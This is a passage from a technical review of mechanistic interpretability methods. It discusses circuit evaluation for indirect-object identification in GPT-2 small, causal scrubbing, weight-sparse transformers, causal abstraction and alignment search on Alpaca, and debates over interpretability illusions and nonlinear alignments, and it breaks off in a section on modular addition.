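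Wang and colleagues next asked why these heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it could attend to, and then copies a third vector, the value. Earlier components could influence any of the three. Wang and colleagues ruled out the values because the heads seemed just to copy. They ruled out the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before anything marks her as the answer. That left the queries at the final word. They chose which paths to patch next by reasoning in this way about how an algorithm for the task would have to work. This led them to the four S-inhibition heads. Corrupting all four shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" toward the first "John".

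Patching could show that the name movers depend on what these heads write, but not what information it contains. Here the researchers needed another guess. They proposed two signals, one identifying the name to avoid and the other identifying the position to avoid, and designed prompts that changed each signal separately. After patching the S-inhibition heads from these prompts, they measured the following average logit differences:

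| Signal about the name | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while exchanging the names only halves its preference for the right one. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

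$$d \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Here each *s* is 1 for an unchanged signal and −1 for a reversed one, and a random name counts as 0.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so some earlier head must have put that information there. Path patching found four candidates. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first, as one might expect. The other two attend to "went", which would be puzzling without some theory. But Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in 2021. When a sequence A B is followed later by another A, an induction head attends to B and helps to predict it. To find B, it relies on an earlier head that has already copied information about A into B's position. So Wang and colleagues knew to look for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at "went", and they found 4.11 and 2.2.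 On sequences of random tokens, these two heads attend to the previous token more than any others in the model. (The remaining duplicate token head and two induction heads came from a search through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Their attention patterns are less clear.)

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that use the same template and contain three different names. They did not ablate the MLPs. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model, *C* the circuit, and *C* ∖ *K* the circuit after ablating a set of heads *K*.

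Faithfulness requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

Completeness requires that the circuit and the model still match after the same damage to both, so that this quantity is small for every *K* in the circuit:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes gave small differences. A greedy search, which repeatedly added the head that increased the difference most, found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

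Minimality requires every head to matter in at least one situation. Head 8.10, for example, is one of four S-inhibition heads. With the other three removed, the circuit scored 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well lowered the score to 0.24. Every head passed, but for two of the backup heads the change was only about 1% of the full model's score.

For comparison, they tried a circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, so on faithfulness alone it was better than the 26-head circuit. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found equally large failures in both circuits.

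If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject's name. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. I think this result is still better evidence than another ablation, because the model was intact.

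A circuit could also match the model's mean score while making different mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) returns to the same circuit and measures whether it agrees with the model on the prompts the model gets right and on those it gets wrong.

The list of heads also leaves out part of the computation. Ablating any one MLP after the first layer did little damage, but ablating all of them together lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs for later work.

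### Why the number of heads depends on the test

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for any others they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, had started to copy the name. An experimenter who relied on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that tolerate damage, but they did not test this.

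Some of the apparent repair may come from reduced suppression. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, is a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a name that earlier heads have raised. With the name movers ablated, it has less to suppress, so the total falls by less than expected even if no other head replaces them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies such offsetting heads by treating ablation as one setting on a scale of signal strength. Its experiment on this circuit varies the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 across seven settings, from half strength through zero to seven times normal strength in the wrong direction, to measure how strongly later heads are coupled to it.

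Scores also depend on what replaces an ablated activation. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. Using an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have failed to remove whatever information those prompts share, including the fact that a name occurs twice.

Changing the test can greatly change the size of the circuit. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the smallest set of heads sufficient for IOI and found that three of the four S-inhibition heads are enough at a pass mark of 0.9. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, so three is the minimum. At a pass mark of 0.95 the minimum rises to four, at least among the heads searched. Five other versions of GPT-2 small, trained with one recipe from different random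 starting points, needed two or three heads at 0.95. S-inhibition heads can't produce a name by themselves, so this test presumably measures control over the answer while the rest of the network runs as usual. Three, 13 and 26 are all reasonable counts because they answer slightly different questions.

Other published circuits may be larger than they need to be. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

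Redundancy also varies between models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for small subspaces of the activations that control the answer in six models, one at the repeated name and one at the final word. It then removed them. In GPT-2 small, removing the subspace at the repeated name reduced a score for telling the names apart to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In the other five models, removing either subspace alone left the score between 0.72 and 0.97, while removing both reduced it to 0.55 or less.

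### More than one explanation can pass

A better search may not settle which circuit is the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and then looked for it in the network, several algorithms matched the network under causal tests, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network.

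For example, a network could compute "exactly one of *a* and *b* is true" as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". A network with spare neurons could contain pieces of both calculations, and a test that compares only outputs could not distinguish them. An explanation of a language model has to match far more behaviour, which should rule out some candidates, but the IOI circuits suggest that others remain.

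Finding even one smallest circuit may be too hard. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a multilayer perceptron contains a circuit of at most *u* units that gives the same output as the whole network. This holds both when the circuit must match the network on one particular input and when it must match on every possible input. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network.

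One of their proofs turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. A clique is a group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. For any graph, Adolfi and colleagues construct a network with one neuron for each point, one for each connection and two extra. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of size

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

exactly when the graph has a clique of *k* points. For a clique of three, the circuit has three connection neurons, three point neurons and the two extra ones, eight in all. A fast method for finding circuits would therefore also be a fast method for finding cliques. The problem remains hard when the circuit is small or the layers are narrow, and Adolfi and colleagues show that approximate solutions are infeasible too.

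These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier than networks designed to encode a hard puzzle. The three-head result for GPT-2 small is exact because the answer was small, which left only 10,296 pairs of heads to rule out. Checking every subset of the model's 144 heads would mean trying about 10<sup>43</sup> subsets. For larger circuits, experimenters have to rely on searches that may miss the best answer, or use some idea of the algorithm to decide where to look.

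### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far mostly ask whether a set of components is enough. They don't check the description of what each component does. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proposed a test that does. An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable, so the experimenter swaps them and checks whether the behaviour survives:

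1. State what each component's output is supposed to depend on.
2. For each component, pick another input at random that agrees with the original in that respect, and use the activation from that input. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, use any input at all.
3. Apply the same rule to the inputs of each component, working back through the network, and measure how much of the performance remains.

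Wang and colleagues' data show that the S-inhibition heads pass on more than the position of the first "John". If they passed on only that, swapping their outputs between prompts with different names in the same positions would not change the logit difference. The swap lowered it from 3.55 to 2.45, so a description that mentions only position misses almost a third of the effect.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than replacing unwanted activations with an average, because it inserts many values that really occur instead of one fixed value, and the behaviour has to persist with all of them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports using it to refine explanations of induction in a small language model and of a network that classifies sequences of parentheses. Someone still has to supply the explanation, and one that passes may not be the only one that would.

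### Training networks with simpler circuits

In GPT-2 small, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each component connects to almost everything. To avoid this difficulty, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

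They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, replacing everything else with its average over the training data. Among models that predicted code equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models' circuits. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks.

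The units were also much smaller than whole attention heads. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket detector over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) analyses single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually,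 far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

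Even in the sparse models, the circuits may not describe what the network does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs fail causal scrubbing. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on children's stories and found that they usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had reported. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" if it began with a female name and "is" if it began with a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, though the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10.

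A simplified version of IOI produced a more worrying result. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that used this shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender. The original model was right 81% of the time on those same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the shortcut.

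Drori blames the search and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. He had also replaced deleted activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits in his models, whereas Gao and colleagues had generally found the opposite. He suspects that replacing them with averages would have been more faithful, but with averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had around 100 nodes.

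### Applying sparsity to existing models

A larger objection is that a sparse model is a different network, so explaining how it closes a string doesn't explain how GPT-2 does. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. This suggests that the two models share some representations, but it falls far short of showing that they run the same circuit.

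Later work makes existing models sparser instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further so that its attention heads use far fewer connections, without making it worse at predicting text. The circuits that account for most of the model's behaviour become orders of magnitude smaller, though the paper warns against treating them as complete explanations. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee simplicity. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

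Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, leave the model's training alone and rewrite its weights. They approximate a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. An experimenter can ablate these units one at a time. Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters and needed fewer connections than rival methods to reach the same circuit scores.

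They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The approximation errors accumulated, so they had to retrain the remaining entries. The result predicted text about as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start, with less than 1% as much training data. On IOI, ablating the sparsely trained model's circuits barely hurt its performance or even improved it, while ablating the rewritten GPT-2's circuits lowered its score. But the retraining had changed the weights, so even these circuits come from a model similar to GPT-2 small, not the one Wang and colleagues studied.

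## Price comparison in Alpaca: testing a proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues had a rough algorithm for identifying indirect objects, but they built their circuit one patch at a time. In causal abstraction, the researcher instead writes down a complete algorithm first and then tests whether its variables correspond to parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory and shows that it also covers activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing.

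In this theory, an algorithm is a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the inputs or from earlier variables. A researcher can intervene on the algorithm by forcing one variable to take some value and recomputing everything that depends on it. A researcher can intervene on a network in the same way by overwriting an activation. An alignment pairs each variable with some part of the network. If matching interventions on the algorithm and the network always produce matching outputs, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

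### Swapping one variable

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the source, records the value of one variable, and then runs the algorithm on the base with that variable fixed at the recorded value. The same intervention on the network is called activation patching. The algorithm's output predicts what the patched network should output.

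Suppose the task is to say whether a price lies between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and the algorithm checks each bound separately:

| Run | Price | At least 1.30? | At most 8.55? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | no | yes | no |
| Source | 9.50 | yes | no | no |
| Base with the source's lower-bound check | 0.50 | yes | yes | yes |

Both prices are out of range, so both ordinary runs end in "no". After the swap, the algorithm outputs "yes". If some part of the network holds the result of the lower-bound check, copying that part from the 9.50 run into the 0.50 run should make the network output "yes" as well. If the part instead holds the final answer or the mid-point of the range, the copy changes nothing, because both runs have the same answer and the same range.

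Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the score over many such pairs:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where network and algorithm agree after the swap}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

Because many swaps should not change the answer, a swap that does nothing can still get a moderate IIA, so the score means little without a baseline.

### Four algorithms for one instruction

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this test on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model made by training LLaMA to follow instructions. They prompted the model to say yes if an item cost between two amounts and no otherwise, then gave it a price between $0.00 and $9.99. They kept the two amounts $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes with smaller or larger gaps. With gaps in that range, it was right 85% of the time.

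Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms:

- Left boundary: check the price against the lower bound and store the result. A later step brings in the upper bound.
- Left and right boundary: store the result of both checks, and answer yes if both are true.
- Mid-point distance: find the middle of the range, and answer yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width. The experiment looked only for the mid-point.
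- Bracket identity: store the two bounds together as one interval, and compare the price with it at the end.

All four give the right answer for every possible price, so Alpaca's answers alone can't show which one it uses.

### Learning a rotation

A researcher still has to find where in the network a variable might be. Swapping individual neurons works only if some neurons encode that variable and nothing else. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives the usual reason to doubt this, which is that networks often spread information over overlapping directions. Distributed alignment search therefore rotates the activation space before the swap and rotates it back afterwards.

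Suppose a network stores a variable as the sum of two neurons' activations and uses their difference for something else. The activations are (1, 3) on the base input and (4, 2) on the source input. Replacing either neuron's base activation with its source activation changes both the sum and the difference. A 45-degree rotation gives new axes, one along the sum and one along the difference. Replacing only the coordinate along the sum axis and rotating back gives (2, 4), which has the source's sum of 6 and the base's difference (second minus first) of 2.

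In general, with activations *h* and a rotation matrix *R*, the patched activation is

$$h' = R^{\top}\left[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

where *m* is a list of ones for the rotated coordinates that belong to the variable and zeros for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts *R* until the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. Alpaca has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream at each position, so *R* has 16.8 million entries. Earlier versions of the method required the researcher to choose how many coordinates a variable gets. Wu and colleagues made the search learn this too, and in successful runs each variable needed 5–10% of the coordinates.

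### Which algorithms fitted

Wu and colleagues trained a separate alignment at each of seven layers and at each position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. These were the best scores, along with typical scores for a random rotation:

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
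| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The boundary algorithms match or exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. This is possible because a swap occasionally puts the model in a better state than it reached by itself. The other two algorithms do only modestly better than a random rotation. The left-boundary algorithm's slightly higher score is not evidence against a check on the upper bound, because that algorithm makes a weaker claim and aligning two variables at once is harder than aligning one.

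The scores were highest around layer 10 just after the price, and at the last position before the answer. They were much lower at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca computes the checks at the earlier position and later copies the results to the end.

An alignment with millions of adjustable entries might only fit the examples that produced it, so its performance under new conditions matters more:

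- An alignment trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51.
- With irrelevant text in front of the instruction, the best score was 0.83.
- When the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", the best score was again 0.83. The alignment changed most in the top layers at the last position, which suggests that the model combines the checks with the particular answer words only at a late stage.
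- On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the best score was 0.71, and the pattern across layers and positions was similar to the original one. Alpaca may be running the same checks and narrowly missing the right output.

Wu and colleagues also ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights. Some alignments scored 0.69, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. The search could even find a direction that made the untrained model favour the words "dog" and "give". These alignments fell to zero on every transfer test and on another random model.

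The transfer results make it unlikely that the boundary checks are an accident of the search. But each variable is only the result of a comparison, so the study doesn't explain how Alpaca compares two decimal numbers. It also couldn't have detected an algorithm that nobody proposed, and Méloux and colleagues' results on small networks show that several algorithms can fit at once. More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied the same kind of search to arithmetic and concluded that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

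### Can a patch create the variable it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap along a learned direction can succeed by opening a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

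Unit 1 carries the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only unit 3 does any work. Now take a base input of 1, with hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5, with activations (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is

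$$0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$$

This patch also works perfectly, though neither unit contributed to the original output. The difference between the two inputs shows up in unit 1, and the patch spreads it to unit 2, which then affects the output.

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues returned to indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, which read it, but it had seemed to play little part. Its 3,072 neurons write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three quarters of its activation space has no effect on anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the position signal in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch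 removed, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed:

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for that column they removed only what the name movers' queries can't read.)

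The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect under these checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect once the part that can't influence the output is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. They acknowledge that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel. But they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two communicating components, and they think it implausible that all these MLPs contain cancelling signals.

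The same effect may explain why earlier researchers could replace a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by slightly changing one MLP's weights, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are roughly equivalent to patches along a single direction, and that removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminates almost all of the edits' effect.

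Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. In their view, these are simply facts about distributed representations. They point out that unit 3 in the tiny network, the obviously right answer, also fails the test, because removing the disconnected part of its direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

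This calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than before. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the output to 5. Rescaling does the same for the suspect direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. In GPT-2, the corresponding rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

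In their reply, Wu and colleagues also discuss the experiments. The patch to GPT-2's MLP made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything, not a misleading success. They add that a patch could remove half of a very small preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that supplies half of the effect matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone. For the factual examples, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will overfit, and that the only algorithm it tests is "return the source's answer".

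The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2, they got 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. Alpaca's alignments were also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely, since everything that earlier components add at a position has to pass through it. The MLP result is still a reason not to judge a direction by its effect on the output alone. The problem there was easier to spot because Wang and colleagues' patching had already shown which components GPT-2 uses for the task.

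Restricting the search to rotations doesn't remove the danger. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also imitate a proposed variable by linking features that have no causal relation in the network. In one example, such a map makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Finding an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, because the network might represent it nonlinearly.

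### Any algorithm, any network

A rotation is a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
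2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption makes the result intuitive. If every input produces unique activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and make the swap produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, much as a powerful probe on Othello-GPT could compute the board by itself. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this assumption, if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a real computer. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

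The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps, starting with a small multilayer perceptron that decides whether two pairs of vectors are alike in being equal or unequal:

$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big)$$

With linear maps, algorithms that store the result of one or both inner comparisons fitted the early layers well but the third much less well. With nonlinear maps, they fitted almost perfectly at every layer, so the conclusion that the network has finished using those results by the third layer depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps scored over 80% even before the perceptron was trained. An algorithm that just stores the first vector stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

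They then tested how models identify indirect objects, using Pythia, a family of language models with downloadable versions from throughout training. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps also aligned the algorithm with smaller models, and perfectly with untrained models of every size. The proof doesn't cover untrained models, which violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiments extend beyond it in this respect. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with this model almost perfectly at every step, while the alignment from a linear map improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

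In these tests, the training and test sentences drew on the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for each, the nonlinear maps scored low on the test sentences. Wu and colleagues' alignments for the random LLaMA also failed transfer tests, but those for the trained Alpaca passed.

### What the intervention cannot settle

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is "vacuous without assumptions about how models encode information". If the other assumptions hold for the prices that Alpaca gets right, some nonlinear map would align the mid-point algorithm perfectly on those prices, even though the best rotation reached only 0.70. The evidence for boundary checks therefore depends on first assuming that Alpaca encodes its variables linearly. Researchers who accept that assumption can use interventions to compare algorithms, but they can't use them to choose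 the algorithm and the encoding together.

Researchers faced this problem earlier with probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the dispute over expressive versus constrained maps among the debates that newer interpretability work has repeated. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were one response, but the field never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. They find it suggestive that linear maps track Pythia's performance, but say they can't formalize this intuition.

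Linearity has some independent support in transformers, since attention heads and neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence of more complex representations and recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, even though they carry a greater risk of false pathways. Linearity is a reasonable working assumption for Alpaca, but the price experiment didn't establish it.

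### Proposed repairs

Some repairs add conditions that an alignment must meet. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three: no part of the network may correspond to two variables, a map scores lower if it ignores a real causal influence, and the tests intervene on several variables at once to catch interactions. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

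Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, instead require agreement at every step. They treat the network and the algorithm as programs with the same number of steps. An abstraction function decodes activations into symbols, such as "the price is above the lower bound", and a concretization function turns symbols back into activations. Four axioms must then hold for all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

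- Prefix equivalence: running the algorithm from the start up to any step gives the symbols decoded from the network at that step.
- Component equivalence: any single step of the algorithm, starting from the network's decoded symbols, gives the next decoded symbols.
- Prefix replaceability: putting the algorithm in place of the network up to any step leaves the final output the same.
- Component replaceability: so does putting it in place of any single step.

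Interchange accuracy compares only final outputs, so it can miss a disagreement at an intermediate step. Checking each step separately isn't enough either, because errors can accumulate. If ten steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs, the result could, in the worst case, be wrong on half of the inputs. Researchers can estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an earlier analysis of modular addition and to a small two-block transformer that they trained on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten conditions on five true-or-false variables, and the network must determine whether all ten can hold together. They concluded that the first block parses the conditions and the second tests different assignments of true and false, of which there are only 32. The axioms make such an explanation easier to refute. But the researcher still chooses the abstraction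 function, which works much like a probe, so it is still unclear how complex that function should be allowed to be.

Other methods require the researcher to specify less of the algorithm in advance. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a method in which the researcher specifies only which answers a variable can produce and which of those answers a swap should yield. On a standard benchmark, this method performed about as well as an alignment trained on the algorithm's predicted answers.

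Sun and Toneva don't ask for the algorithm at all. Their method tests whether two networks share one:

1. Find each network's circuit for the task, and make variants of the network by altering components outside it. The variants should still run the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one variant into those of another.
3. Check whether two variants of the same network resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the other network.

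If both networks use the same algorithm, the answer to the last check should be yes about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the answer is always yes, the score is 0. On the hard-coded transformers for detecting permutations, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against counting. On indirect objects, models from the same family averaged 0.73 against each other in one family and 0.92 in the other, while GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 against Pythia models. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

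If the score is high, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters in place of one with 2.8 billion. The method still has the encoding problem because it measures similarity with linear maps, and it requires somebody to have already found the circuits by experiment. Even a perfect score would show only that two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying it.

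## Modular addition and permutations: competing explanations of the same networks

The price experiment did not show how Alpaca compares two decimals, and this is hard to work out from the weights of such a large model. A small network that only does arithmetic is easier to study because researchers can test it on every possible input and mathematicians understand the task completely. Even so, two teams that reverse engineered the same kind of network reached different conclusions about its algorithm.

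Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a dial with positions 0 to 112. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 past a full turn, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons to do this addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but it failed on most of the others until around the 10,000th pass through the training data. Then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

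### Periodic weights

The network begins by looking up a vector of 128 numbers for each input. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to this table of vectors, which rewrites the values for 0, 1, 2 and so on as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles between 0 and 113. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed.

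This pattern suggested an algorithm. Write *w* for 2π*k*/113. A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency give the coordinates of a point on a circle, at angle *wa* for the input *a*. Adding two angles wraps around after a full turn, just as modular addition does. The network can add the angles with the standard identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

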